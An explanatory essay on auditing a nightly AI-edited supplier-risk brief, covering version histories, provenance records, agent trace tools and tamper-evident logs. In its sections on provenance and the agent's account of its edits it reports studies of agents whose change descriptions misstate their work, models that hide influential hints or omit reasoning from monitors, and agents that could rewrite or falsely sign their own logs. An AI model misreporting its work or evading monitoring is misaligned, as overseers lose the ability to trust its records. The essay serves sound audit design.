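The current text, revision 305, is the weakest candidate. It can't show what the manager read in March, and while the agent can still change it, it is at most what Duranti calls a "record in becoming". If the auditor relies on it on 15 June and saves a copy, that copy can be a record of the audit. Duranti accepts the last version of an interactive government document as the final record of a transaction if nobody has deleted data from it. Otherwise, a log of changes would normally have to accompany it. The brief lost its 30-day threshold in April, so its last version isn't enough on its own.

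A dated snapshot works much better. In *R is for Recordari*, Duranti proposed saving a complete, working image of VanMap at the close of each business day, with its identifying details attached. The same schedule would capture every nightly revision of the brief, though it could miss a version if a colleague edited the brief twice in one afternoon. But automatic copies aren't yet records. InterPARES defines a backup as a copy for recovering a system, and the copies are only backups if the company never treats them as evidence. The copy of revision 212 becomes a record of the purchase when the company sets it aside for that purpose and links it to the contract. On the continuum view, the company should later link it to revision 240 as well.

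The third candidate is the sequence of changes. InterPARES considered treating the last version, a complete log of changes and the identifying details of both as a single record. Duranti accepted this only if the organisation itself used the whole set as its record, which she considered very unlikely because it was so impractical. She also thought it impractical to keep every version that anyone opened for use. Those judgements date from about 2006 and concerned complex interactive systems. They look out of date for a few pages of text, since many software teams now work from a full version history every day.

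Her condition about use still matters, because a team that never consults the history may not notice that it is incomplete. To recover revision 212 from revision 305, the auditor would have to undo 93 revisions, and one missing change could produce a text that nobody ever read. Unlike a single snapshot, a complete sequence would show when the threshold changed, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had relied on the old threshold. Signing the contract wasn't an edit to the brief, so the sequence wouldn't include it unless someone added it.

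## What do version histories keep, and what do they lose?

An auditor can recover an earlier version of a document only if some software saved it, or saved enough to rebuild it. The software can keep a complete copy of every version, only the differences between versions, or a log of every editing operation. Any of these can work for a few pages of text. The bigger risks are that someone tidies up the history or that the product deletes old versions to save space.

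### Three ways to keep a history

The simplest method is to save a full snapshot after every revision. The auditor can then recover revision 212 of the invented brief by opening the 212th snapshot, even if snapshot 211 is damaged.

Snapshots of text take up little storage, so the usual objection to keeping them is weak. If the brief takes up 40 kilobytes, 305 copies take up about 12 megabytes, roughly as much as a few phone photos. Ten years of nightly copies would take up about 146 megabytes. Logs of the agent's runs are larger, but if each were 2 megabytes, 305 of them would still take up only 610 megabytes.

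A system that stores differences keeps one revision in full and a diff for each of the others. If the full copy is revision 1, the software rebuilds revision 212 by applying 211 diffs in order. If the full copy is revision 305, the software undoes 93 diffs. If the system also saved a full copy every 50 revisions, for instance, the software could start from revision 200 and apply 12 diffs.

The extra copies also limit the damage from a missing diff. If the diff for revision 205 is lost, every revision from 205 to 249 is in doubt, but the next full copy, revision 250, is unaffected. A hash of revision 212, saved on the night the agent wrote it, would show whether the rebuilt text was correct, but it couldn't be used to recover the correct text.

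An operation log records each edit as an instruction. Raising the invented brief's threshold from 30 to 60 days takes two operations, such as "delete the character at position 1,840" and "insert 6 at position 1,840". To rebuild revision 212, the software starts from an empty page and replays every operation in order through the last one in that revision. The log therefore has to mark where each revision ended, or at least timestamp every operation.

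Replaying the log of edits can recover states that nobody saved as a version. If the manager had opened the brief in the middle of a nightly run, the log could show the half-edited page. But the method is fragile, because every position depends on all the earlier edits. If one ten-letter insertion is missing, every later edit further down the page lands ten characters away from where it should. If the agent replaces the whole file every night, the log contains only one deletion and one insertion per run, so it is no more detailed than a set of snapshots.

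### How Git identifies a version

Git, the version-control program that Karpathy's LLM Wiki relies on, uses snapshots. It doesn't store a diff for each commit, as a saved revision is called in Git. According to Git's documentation, the program calculates the diff when a user asks to see it. (Git may compress similar files together to save space, but it still returns their exact contents.)

Saving revision 212 creates three linked objects:

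1. A blob holds the full text of the brief. Its ID is a hash of its type and contents, so in practice a different text has a different ID.
2. A tree lists the files in the folder, with the ID of each one.
3. A commit contains the ID of the tree and the ID of its parent, which here is revision 211. It also names an author and a committer, with a time for each, and has a message.

Git reuses whatever hasn't changed. If a commit changes two files in a repository of 1,000, Git creates two new blobs and points to the existing ones for the other 998.

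Suppose in May someone wants revision 212 to show a 60-day threshold, so that the manager's decision looks routine. Changing the text produces a blob with a new ID. The tree contains that ID, so the tree's ID changes too, and so does the commit's. Revision 213 still lists the original revision 212 as its parent, so the forger has to remake revision 213 and every revision after it, each with a new ID. By June the forged history has 94 new commit IDs, from revision 212 to revision 305, while the first 211 stay the same.

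A program could forge the history in seconds, and the result would be consistent. The auditor could detect the forgery only with a commit ID or a copy from before it happened. If the manager had pasted the commit ID of revision 212 into the contract file on 14 March, that 40-character string would identify the exact text and the whole history leading up to it. Audit logs can use a similar chain of hashes.

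A commit's ID doesn't prove who wrote the commit or when, because Git accepts whatever author name and time the committing computer supplies. The ID also retrieves the text only if Git still has the object.

### How a Git history loses versions

Git never alters an object, but it may delete one that nothing points to any more. It looks for objects by starting from its branches, its tags and its reflogs, which are lists of where each branch used to point, and following the links from there. Git promises never to delete an object that it can reach this way. Several everyday commands leave old commits out of reach:

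- **Amending** replaces the latest commit with a corrected one. The branch now points to the new commit, and only the reflog still lists the old one. When that entry expires, Git may delete the old commit.
- **Rebasing** recreates a series of commits on top of a different starting point. The copies have new IDs, so an ID that the manager noted in March may no longer match anything on the branch.
- **Squashing** combines several commits into one. Suppose the agent writes revisions 201 to 230 on its own branch, where managers read them, and the company squashes them when it merges the work into the main branch. The main history then jumps from revision 200 to revision 230. If someone deletes the agent's branch afterwards, nothing points to revision 212.
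- **Force-pushing** replaces a branch on the shared server with the version on one person's computer, even if that version lacks commits that the server had.

A developer might do any of these to make the history easier to read, with no intention of hiding anything. The reflog is of little help to an auditor, because it stays on the computer where the change happened and isn't included when someone downloads the repository from the server.

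Code-hosting services have settings that help preserve version history. On GitHub, a company can let only users with bypass permission delete or update chosen branches and tags, and GitHub selects the rule against deletion by default. Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets* also lists rules that block force pushes and require signed commits, which carry a cryptographic signature from whoever holds the key. These rules need to cover the branch that people read, and the agent's account shouldn't have bypass permission.

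GitHub's "Require linear history" rule can cause old versions to be lost, despite its name. It bans merge commits, which join two branches and keep the history of both, so people have to squash or rebase every pull request.

Tagging is probably the easiest way to protect a particular version. A tag gives a commit a fixed name, and an annotated tag also records who made it, when, and a message such as "version used for the March supplier contract". A tag on revision 212 would keep that commit reachable even if someone squashed the revisions and deleted the branch. People can delete tags, so the rule against deletion should cover them.

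### How online editors thin out old versions

Many companies would keep the brief in a shared online editor instead. These products offer version history mainly so that users can undo mistakes, and their rules for deleting old versions reflect that purpose. Microsoft, for example, bases the automatic version limits in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, on the principle that older versions are less worth restoring. An auditor cares much more about whether anyone relied on a version than about its age.

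Google Docs groups edits into versions and may merge them later. Naming a version prevents this, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, but a document can have only 40 named versions and a spreadsheet only 15. An agent that named every nightly revision of a document would reach the limit in less than six weeks, so it is better to name only the versions that somebody used. The file's owner can permanently delete all the unnamed versions. People without permission to edit a file can't see its history, so an auditor with view-only access would see only the current text.

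The edit history of a cell in Google Sheets may leave out changes made by formulas. If the invented brief calculated each supplier's delay from its delivery dates, a delay could fall from 45 days to 25 without an entry in the history of the cell showing the delay.

An auditor who fetches the history with a program may get fewer revisions than the editor shows. Google's reference page for that request, *Method*, warns that the list may be incomplete for frequently edited files and omit older revisions. If revision 212 isn't on the list, the auditor should still look for it in the editor.

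Google Drive has different rules for uploaded files such as PDFs and Word documents. It typically keeps an old version for 30 days but may delete it sooner once the file has 100 versions. Users can exempt up to 200 versions by marking them "Keep Forever", as Google's *Manage file revisions* explains.

SharePoint's standard setting keeps 500 major versions with no time limit, according to Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts*. But Microsoft recommends the automatic setting, which keeps up to 500 versions from the past 30 days. After that it keeps one version an hour until day 60, one a day until day 180, and one a week from then on. In *Maximizing Microsoft 365 storage*, Harvard's IT department (HUIT) announced a switch to this setting and plans to trim existing versions.

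In smaller products, how long versions are kept often depends on the customer's subscription. An older guide from Notion lists 30 days on its personal and team plans and no limit on Enterprise. The writing app Craft keeps versions for 7, 30 or 180 days. It takes a snapshot after every 60 minutes of active editing, so an agent that finishes its nightly run in five minutes might never trigger one. Capacities, a note-taking app, saves at most one version every 15 minutes. Restoring an old version leaves attached files in their current state, so an auditor could see text from March beside an attachment from June.

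The table applies these rules to revision 212, which was 93 days old when the auditor opened the brief.

| Where the company keeps the brief | Is revision 212 still there on 15 June? |
|---|---|
| Google Docs | Very likely if someone named it, otherwise perhaps |
| A Word file uploaded to Google Drive | Probably not, unless someone marked it "Keep Forever" |
| SharePoint with the standard limit | Yes, if the agent saves once a night |
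| SharePoint with automatic limits | Probably, if the agent saves once a night |
| Notion | Only on the Enterprise plan |
| Craft | Only on the Team or Business plan, and only if the run triggered a snapshot |

A later audit might find fewer revisions. Revision 212 turns 180 days old on 10 September, and SharePoint's automatic setting keeps only one version a week once versions reach that age, so a nightly revision has about a one-in-seven chance of surviving.

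Frequent saving can also push older versions out of the history. At one save a night, 500 versions cover more than 16 months. If the agent saves after each of 20 steps, they cover only 25 nights, and revision 212 is gone by about 8 April, before the threshold changes. The company would do better to save only once, at the end of each run.

When a SharePoint user deletes a version, it goes to the recycle bin. When SharePoint deletes a version for exceeding the version history limits, it skips the recycle bin, so nobody can recover it from there. Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive* lists the exceptions. A retention policy, or a hold that preserves files for a legal case, overrides the limits, and marking a document as a record blocks the deletion of its versions. A retention label alone doesn't override the limits. SharePoint logs the deletion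 of versions that exceed the limits, so an auditor might learn when a version was deleted but be unable to read it.

Storing versions costs vendors money, especially for large office files. A 20-megabyte slide deck with 500 versions takes up 10 gigabytes. In one of Microsoft's examples, the automatic setting cuts version storage by 96% within six months. The same cut would save about 19 megabytes on 500 versions of the invented brief, which is too little to justify losing the text behind a contract.

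### What a perfect text history leaves out

If the company has kept all 305 revisions intact, the auditor can see that revision 240 raised the threshold, but not what the agent had been told to do, which model it ran on, which sources it read or what alternatives it rejected. Someone could put all that in the commit message, but Git doesn't require it. The history also doesn't show who read or relied on revision 212.

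Software developers have the same problem with code that agents write. They usually trace a line with git blame, which finds the last commit that changed it. But Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by the technology consultancy, notes that git blame can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. Since early 2026, several projects have tried to attach the missing information to commits. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the coding-tool company, records which lines came from an AI.

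With Agent Trace, the auditor would use git blame to find the commit behind the 60-day threshold, look up the trace for that commit, and find the line range that contains the threshold. The trace can label the range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation that produced the text.

Most of the information in a trace record is optional. The shortest record the specification allows shows only that, for example, an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time. Even a full record only links to the conversation, so it loses much of its value if the vendor deletes that page. Line ranges must point to lines that exist, so it isn't clear how a trace would show that an agent had deleted a warning.

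Cursor deliberately lets developers decide where to store the traces. One implementation, the *agent-trace CLI* on PyPI, writes them to a folder on the user's own computer, outside the repository, with an option to share them through Git. The specification also leaves open what should happen after a rebase, when the commit IDs change. An optional hash of the text can help find moved lines, but the specification's example uses MurmurHash, which is designed for speed and does not protect against deliberate tampering.

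Entire, a company founded by former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, launched a tool in February 2026 that saves conversations with AI agents. It collects the prompts, the transcript, the agent's tool use, the list of changed files and, when available, the token usage (see Entire's *Capture Checkpoints*). When someone commits the work, the tool adds a checkpoint ID to the commit message and stores the session on a separate branch. A reviewer at TechStackups built a project with it and found that it captured the agent's reasoning well, but that rewinding to an earlier state was less straightforward than the documentation suggested.

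| What the auditor wants to know | Git commit | Cursor's Agent Trace | Entire checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text | Yes | No, but it can name the commit | Yes, through the linked commit |
| The prompt | Only if someone adds it to the message | Through an optional link | Yes |
| The sources the agent read | Only if someone adds them | Through an optional link | Often, from the log of tool use |
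| Rejected alternatives | Only if someone adds them | Through an optional link | Those that appear in the transcript |
| Who read or relied on the text | No | No | No |

When the ID is in the commit message, the link to the session data can survive rebasing, amending and squashing, because the message usually stays with a commit when someone rewrites the history (Scarlett, 2026, *The Entire CLI*). On GitLab, another code-hosting service, squash merges drop the line containing the ID by default, according to Entire's *Checkpoints*. The session data still exists, but the commit no longer links to it until someone changes GitLab's message template.

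Sessions can also go missing in other ways. The tool normally makes no checkpoint if the agent changed no files or if nobody committed the work. For the invented brief, that would exclude a night when the agent read a memo about the threshold and decided to leave the rule alone, which an auditor might want to see. A developer can also decline, when prompted, to link a commit to its session. A team can switch off the automatic upload of sessions, and a "clean" command deletes session data.

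There are sometimes good reasons to delete a transcript, since it can contain passwords and other secrets. Entire's tool tries to remove these before permanent storage, but Entire describes this as "best-effort". Anyone can read the secrets it misses if the repository is public.

*Verifiable agent conversations*, a draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), combines the two approaches in one format. It covers both what an agent produced and how the agent produced it, with entries for messages, tool use, reasoning and events. If products adopted something like it, an auditor could compare sessions from different vendors without learning a new layout for each.

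### Saving the old state before the edit

Even a good version history is no use if the system starts saving too late. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair a faulty lookup formula in a spreadsheet and document the file before and after the repair. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus attempted the task twice, each time with different software managing its work.

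In the ordinary set-up, Claude Code ran the task in one continuous session. It took a screenshot of the errors, then edited the spreadsheet before it had finished documenting the faulty version. It could no longer capture the errors it had changed, so the before-and-after record was inconsistent. Some formula errors also remained when the file was reopened. The run scored 0.45 out of 1.

The other set-up divided the work among three agents. A manager kept a list of remaining tasks, an executor did one at a time, and a checker inspected the result but was not allowed to change it. The manager listed the missing "before" evidence as unfinished work, so the next executor had to collect it before changing the formula. The checker then reviewed all nine screenshots, and the run scored 0.87.

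The researchers chose this single task as an illustration, and the incomplete repair probably accounts for part of the difference in score. But the order of work was a problem regardless of the score, because once the agent had edited the only copy, better record-keeping couldn't recover the missing evidence. A copy of the spreadsheet made before the agent started would have let it take the remaining screenshots at any time.

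A company can apply this to a nightly brief without using three agents. Before each run, software that the agent can't control saves the current text, including any changes colleagues made that day, and checks that the copy opens. The software lets the agent edit only after the copy passes this check. If the copy fails, the software cancels the run and managers read the previous day's brief.

Entire's tool, by contrast, lets the code go through when it can't upload a session. It shows a warning and keeps the session on the developer's computer, according to Entire's documentation. That is sensible for a developer who needs to publish an urgent fix, but a supplier-risk brief can usually wait until the session is uploaded.

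In the three-agent design, Ma and colleagues discard each executor's working history at the end of its turn and carry forward only the checked facts and reports, which keeps old mistakes from confusing the next executor. An auditor would need that history to learn why an executor chose one repair over another, so a company using such a design should save a copy outside the agents' working memory.

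## Can a statement be traced to its source, its editor and a reason?

A complete version history would show the auditor that revision 240 of the invented brief replaced "over 30 days late" with "over 60 days late". To find out where the 60 came from, the auditor needs provenance for that sentence, such as the document behind it, the model that wrote it and the person who approved it. Software can record most of this while the agent works. The reason for the change is much harder to establish, because the agent may have written the only account of it.

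### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, released a general model for provenance in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines its concepts. It belongs to a family of twelve documents, four of which are formal W3C Recommendations, according to Dublin Core's *PROV*. The model has three basic elements:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as a dataset, a chart or one version of a web page.
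- An **activity** is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as an edit.
- An **agent** is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity. The term is broader in PROV than in AI, so the manager, the company and the AI agent would all count.

Named relations connect the elements. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" the activity. The relations point backwards in time, from a result to what it came from.

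*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model with a fictional blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance shows that Derek, who works for a chart company, combined a government dataset with a list of regions. Derek's steps look correct, so Betty checks the dataset and finds no data for one postal area. The government agency issues a corrected dataset and Derek draws a new chart. The newspaper, the chart company and the agency each keep only their own part of the provenance, but Betty can join the parts because they use shared identifiers.

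### The provenance of revision 240

Suppose the new threshold in the invented brief came from a purchasing memo. Each row of the table is one link in the provenance graph.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 240 | was generated by | The nightly run of 11 April |
| Revision 240 | was a revision of | Revision 239 |
| The nightly run | used | Revision 239, as the text to edit |
| The nightly run | used | Version 2 of the purchasing memo, as the source of the rule |
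| The nightly run | used | The delivery data of 10 April, as the source of the figures |
| The nightly run | was associated with | The AI agent, which followed that night's instruction file |
| The AI agent | acted on behalf of | The head of purchasing |
| The threshold sentence | was derived from | The second paragraph of the memo, version 2 |

The last row is probably the most useful to the auditor. Without it, the graph shows that the run used a memo and some delivery data, but not which of them led to the 60. PROV allows this level of detail because a single sentence can be an entity. Tracing every sentence every night would produce a lot of data that nobody reads, so the company might trace only the rules, ratings and figures that people act on.

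The last row is also the hardest to get right. Ordinary software can log that the agent opened the memo, but linking the sentence to a particular paragraph usually requires relying on the agent's own account or comparing the two texts later. The agent may cite a source that it didn't follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of models that had been asked to stay faithful to a source. With sources that the paper calls "opposing", GPT-4o, an older model, mainly failed by overriding the source without mentioning it. In 65% of cases, and 97% of cases on safety and social topics, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. An agent is less likely to depart from a purchasing memo in this way. Still, the company should store the cited paragraph next to the sentence so that the auditor can compare them.

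PROV also allows incomplete records. In the primer's example, the newspaper left out its editorial process and the chart company didn't name its software. So a company could follow the standard and still be unable to say where the 60 came from.

### What to capture for each change

For a change that people may rely on, the company needs to capture at least the following while the agent is running.

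| What to save | For revision 240 | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | The old and new wording, and where it appears | Tell which change the other details explain |
| The source versions | Copies of the memo and the delivery data, with a hash of each | Check whether the sources support the new text |
| The instructions | The instruction file and the prompt that started the run | See whether a person had asked for the change |
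| The model and its configuration | The exact model version, its settings and the tools available to it | Compare this run with other nights, or try to repeat it |
| The tool calls | Searches, opened files and commands, with their results | Find sources that the agent read but didn't cite |
| The responsible person | The head of purchasing | Know whom to ask |
| The approval | Who accepted which version, when, why and on what conditions | Separate reviewed text from unreviewed text |

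The results of the tool calls matter as much as the calls, because a search of a shared folder for "late delivery policy" may return different files in June than it did in April. The model entry has to name the model that actually ran, since a setting such as Notion's Auto can choose a different one each time. An approval should include the hash of the approved text, because "approved the brief" could refer to any of 305 revisions. Tools that attach session records to commits, such as Entire's, can supply several of these rows, but usually not the approval.

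### Why a link is not a fixed source

Many provenance records identify a source only by its web address. PROV treats a changing web page and each of its versions as separate entities, and an address normally leads to the page, not to a particular version. From the address alone, an auditor can tell which page the agent read but not what was on it at the time.

The newspaper in Gil and Miles's example expected to revise its article, so it gave each version its own address and added a general address that redirected to the current version. A company can do the same with its own documents and require agents to cite "revision 212" instead of "the brief". The company can't make a supplier keep versions this way, so the agent's software has to save a copy of any outside page when the agent reads it.

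Adding an access date or a hash to a link helps only if someone kept the page as it was on that date. Hashing a whole web page may cause false alarms, because a new advertisement or a displayed time changes the hash even if the cited paragraph stays the same. It is safer to save the full page and also hash the cited passage separately.

A self-updating document is an especially poor source for another to link to. If an agent has rewritten a linked wiki page 60 times, the link still opens a plausible page on the right subject, and the auditor may not realise that the cited sentence has changed. With a broken link, the auditor at least knows that something is missing.

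### How errors pass between documents

Betty quoted the article on her blog before she noticed the problem with the crime chart. The newspaper later published a corrected version, but her quotation still came from the first one. Correcting a source doesn't change what people have already copied from it. In the example, the agency fixed its dataset in a little over a day, but the replacement chart appeared about a month after the faulty one. Provenance can speed up such corrections because someone who finds an error can search for everything derived from the faulty version, though the search misses any document with no record of its sources.

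Agents can also pass an error to each other and back. Suppose the agent updating the invented brief misreads a delay of 45 days as 25. The next day, a second agent copies the 25 into a self-updating purchasing report. A week later, the first agent checks the brief against the report, finds the same figure and adds a citation. A manager sees matching figures in two documents, although both figures come from one misreading. If a colleague corrects only the brief, the agent may restore the error the next time it consults the report.

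The two live pages cite each other, so following their links leads in a circle. Their versions can't form a circle, because each version can draw only on versions that already existed. An auditor who follows the versions back will reach the first revision containing the figure 25 and the delivery data containing the 45. The company's software could run the same check automatically and avoid counting the report as confirmation of a figure that came from the brief. This works only if both agents recorded the exact versions they used, and the first company may have no way to check whether this was done for a second company's document.

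### Audit trails for language models

PROV can describe what happened, but something still has to collect the information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common log for the technical history of an LLM system and the human decisions about it. In its example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model and prompt template were in use that day and who had approved them, but this information is often scattered across several systems and email threads.

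In this design, small programs called emitters send an event to the log whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. People add three other kinds of event. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver allows an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that the company has a licence for its data. Each names the person responsible and gives a reason or statement, the scope and any supporting documents. The log can require certain events in a set order, so that a high-risk system's deployment can't be recorded as complete without an earlier approval.

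Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a small open-source Python library. It records training runs and configuration changes, provides a command-line tool for human decisions, and links the entries with hashes. It hasn't had a field trial or a user study, and the paper only sketches how the log would help the bank. The library shows that developers can build such a log fairly easily, but not that auditors can answer their questions with it.

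The library also tracks the model rather than the documents the model edits. For the invented brief, it could show which prompt template was in use on 11 April and who had approved it. Its record of each model response contains a hash and, optionally, a short preview. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that a saved response was genuine, but would have to find the new threshold sentence elsewhere. A company would need to add an event with the fields in the table above for each changed passage.

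The proposal usefully covers records that another company holds. An AI provider that refuses to share its internal logs could still publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. An auditor could then check the link between the two companies' records without seeing the confidential ones.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework from three IBM employees, comes closer to recording individual edits. It proposes an "action provenance graph" that connects prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes. Each tool call and decision point carries a cryptographic signature. When an action is risky enough to need human approval, the graph also records the reviewer's decision to approve, modify or deny it. For revision 240, the auditor could follow the graph from the new sentence back through the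 file edit and the agent's plan to the memo.

This is only a proposal. The paper describes validation as future work, with 50 to 100 test scenarios. The planned measurements include how often the framework blocks attacks and how reliably it can stop an agent, but not whether an auditor can use the graph to explain a past action.

The two papers also disagree about what such records can show. Khan and colleagues expect auditors to reconstruct "causal pathways" from the graph. Ojewale and colleagues say an audit trail gives the order and structure of events "but not causal explanation". The second view seems right. A log can prove that the agent opened the memo at 2:03 and changed the threshold at 2:05, but the agent might have made the same change without the memo. Adding the agent's written reasoning helps only if it reflects what influenced the edit.

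### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that whoever controlled a certain key signed a piece of data, and that the data hasn't changed since. Content Credentials, a provenance system from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), uses signatures mainly for images, video and other media. Each file comes with a signed list of statements, which might name the software that created the file and the edits made since. The list also contains a hash of the content. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature, so it can detect later changes to either the file or the statements.

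Software companies use build attestations in a similar way. The service that turns source code into a finished program signs a statement that it built the program with a given hash from a given version of the code. A customer can then detect whether someone swapped or altered the program after the build, but the attestation is valid even if the code contains a serious bug.

The same limit would apply to the invented brief. The company's server could sign a statement that the 11 April run used a certain model and version 2 of the memo, and that it produced a text with a certain hash. If the memo said 40 days and the agent wrote 60, the signature would still verify. A manager's signed approval shows that someone used the manager's key on that text, but the manager may not have read it. A missing signature doesn't prove much either, because people can remove Content Credentials from a file,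 and many genuine files never had any.

If the agent holds the key that signs its provenance records, it can sign a false account, and so can an attacker who takes control of it. The software that runs the agent should hold that key instead, and people should use separate keys for approvals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signature for each writer, which would let the auditor distinguish the agent's entries from the manager's. Signing individual entries doesn't stop someone from deleting a whole entry, so the log also needs protection against deletion.

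### The agent's account of its edit

An agent usually leaves a short description of each change, and an auditor can check at least part of it against the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the changes. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and in 22% it understated the extent of the changes.

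The overall rate is uncertain because the researchers used an automatic score that caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. The score was based on the length of the description, the types of file it mentioned and the kind of task. It would probably fail to flag "Refreshed delivery figures and improved wording" as a description of revision 240, even though that omits the one change the auditor cares about.

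Other studies are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code about as closely as people's did, with average similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits better than people but were worse at summarising a whole pull request. Matching people is a low standard, though, since an earlier study cited in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that about 44% of commit messages left out either what had changed or why.

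A diff can't show whether the stated reason for an edit is true. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are true by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly affected the answer, and an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a 2025 study that Young describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases. These figures depend partly on how the responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points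 apart. Answering these questions is also much simpler than editing a brief, so the percentages don't apply directly to that task.

Another study cited by Young found that the kind of influence also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 95% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is a problem for an auditor because most influences on a company document look helpful. Suppose the invented agent's instruction file contained the line "keep the list of warnings short". The agent might raise the threshold mainly for that reason but cite only the memo.

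An agent's working may disclose reasons that its final answer leaves out. In a keyword count, Young found that the models' working mentioned the hint about 87% of the time, but their final answers only about 29%. A company that saves only the agent's closing summary may therefore lose the more candid account. Some AI providers don't release the full working, so companies using those providers can't save it.

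Even a model's full written reasoning may become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at omitting things from that reasoning when told to. Because AISI explicitly instructed the models to do this, the result doesn't show how often such omissions happen in ordinary use. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

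AISI is mainly concerned with catching dangerous behaviour, but an auditor reading a saved transcript depends on the same text, in which the agent states its reasons. That text is still worth keeping because it may mention a source or instruction that the auditor would otherwise miss, which gives the auditor a good place to start. The log should label it as the agent's stated reason and keep it separate from the observed events.

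### Running the edit again

An auditor may not be able to settle the matter by repeating the run of 11 April, because the agent may produce a different text even with the same model, brief, memo and instructions. Turning down the randomness in the model's choice of words reduces the variation, but small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can still change a word, which can then change the words after it.

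Reruns are more useful for testing a stated reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with their own statements, describes changing the factor a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For revision 240, the auditor could run the agent 20 times with the memo and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the agent raised the threshold in 18 runs with the memo and in one without it, the memo probably mattered. If it raised the threshold just as often without the memo, the auditor should look for another cause, perhaps in the instruction file.

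Such a test shows what the agent tends to do, but it doesn't show what happened on one night in April. If either the memo or the instruction file would have been enough to make the agent raise the threshold, removing just one would change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Running the test with a newer model gives even weaker evidence about the original edit.

For a rule as important as the threshold, it would be much easier to get a reason from a person before the edit. The head of purchasing could approve the change from 30 to 60 days and explain it in two sentences before the agent updates the brief. People sometimes give misleading reasons too, but the auditor can question the head of purchasing in June, and an explanation dated before the edit can't have been invented afterwards to justify it.

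## How can an auditor tell whether the log itself was changed?

An explanation dated before an edit is good evidence only if nobody could have backdated it. The same applies to everything else an auditor takes from an audit log. One of the most effective protections is simply for the company to give an outsider a short fingerprint of the log to keep after each run. An auditor can then detect any later change to the entries that the fingerprint covers. But no technique can show that the entries were true or that the software logged everything.

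### A log that the agent can edit

Suppose the invented agent keeps its log as a text file in the same folder as the supplier-risk brief, much as Karpathy's LLM Wiki does. The agent can edit every file in the folder, so it can rewrite old log entries as well as add new ones. Even without intending to deceive anyone, it might merge three entries into one when asked to tidy the folder, or garble an old line if it rewrites the whole file every night, as the models tested by Laban and colleagues did with ledgers. A person with access to the folder could make the same changes on purpose. In each case, the auditor would still find a neat file with plausible dates.

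A log can fail in four ways:

- **Altered entries.** The entry for 11 April used to name version 2 of the purchasing memo and now names version 3.
- **Missing entries.** Someone deleted the entry about the memo, or the software never wrote it.
- **False entries.** According to the log, the head of purchasing approved the new threshold, but that never happened.
- **Different logs for different readers.** The company shows one log to the auditor and another to the supplier's lawyers. Each is consistent on its own. Security researchers call this equivocation, or a fork.

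### Separate write permissions

The easiest improvement is to remove the agent's access to the log and have other software write the entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, distinguishes self-recording from independent recording by a separate program, such as a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. Self-recording is weaker evidence because an agent could leave out or change entries about its own actions.

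Sharif also recommends keeping two copies of the log in separate places. The company that runs the agent can keep one in a searchable database for daily use. A compliance team or outside auditor controls the other in append-only storage, and software compares the two every hour or every day.

Separate permissions protect the log from the agent, but not from the people who administer it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a personal computer. Agents can't change its log, but anyone with full administrative control of the computer can stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the log's protections to match. Zhang excludes this kind of attack from the design's guarantees.

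### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it:

previous hash in entry n = SHA-256(entry n − 1)

Each log entry stores a hash of the entire previous entry, computed with a widely used hash function such as SHA-256. The previous entry includes its own stored hash, so each hash depends on all the earlier entries.

The table shows an invented log for the night of revision 240. Its hashes are also invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

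| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:00, the run started | none | 7c1e |
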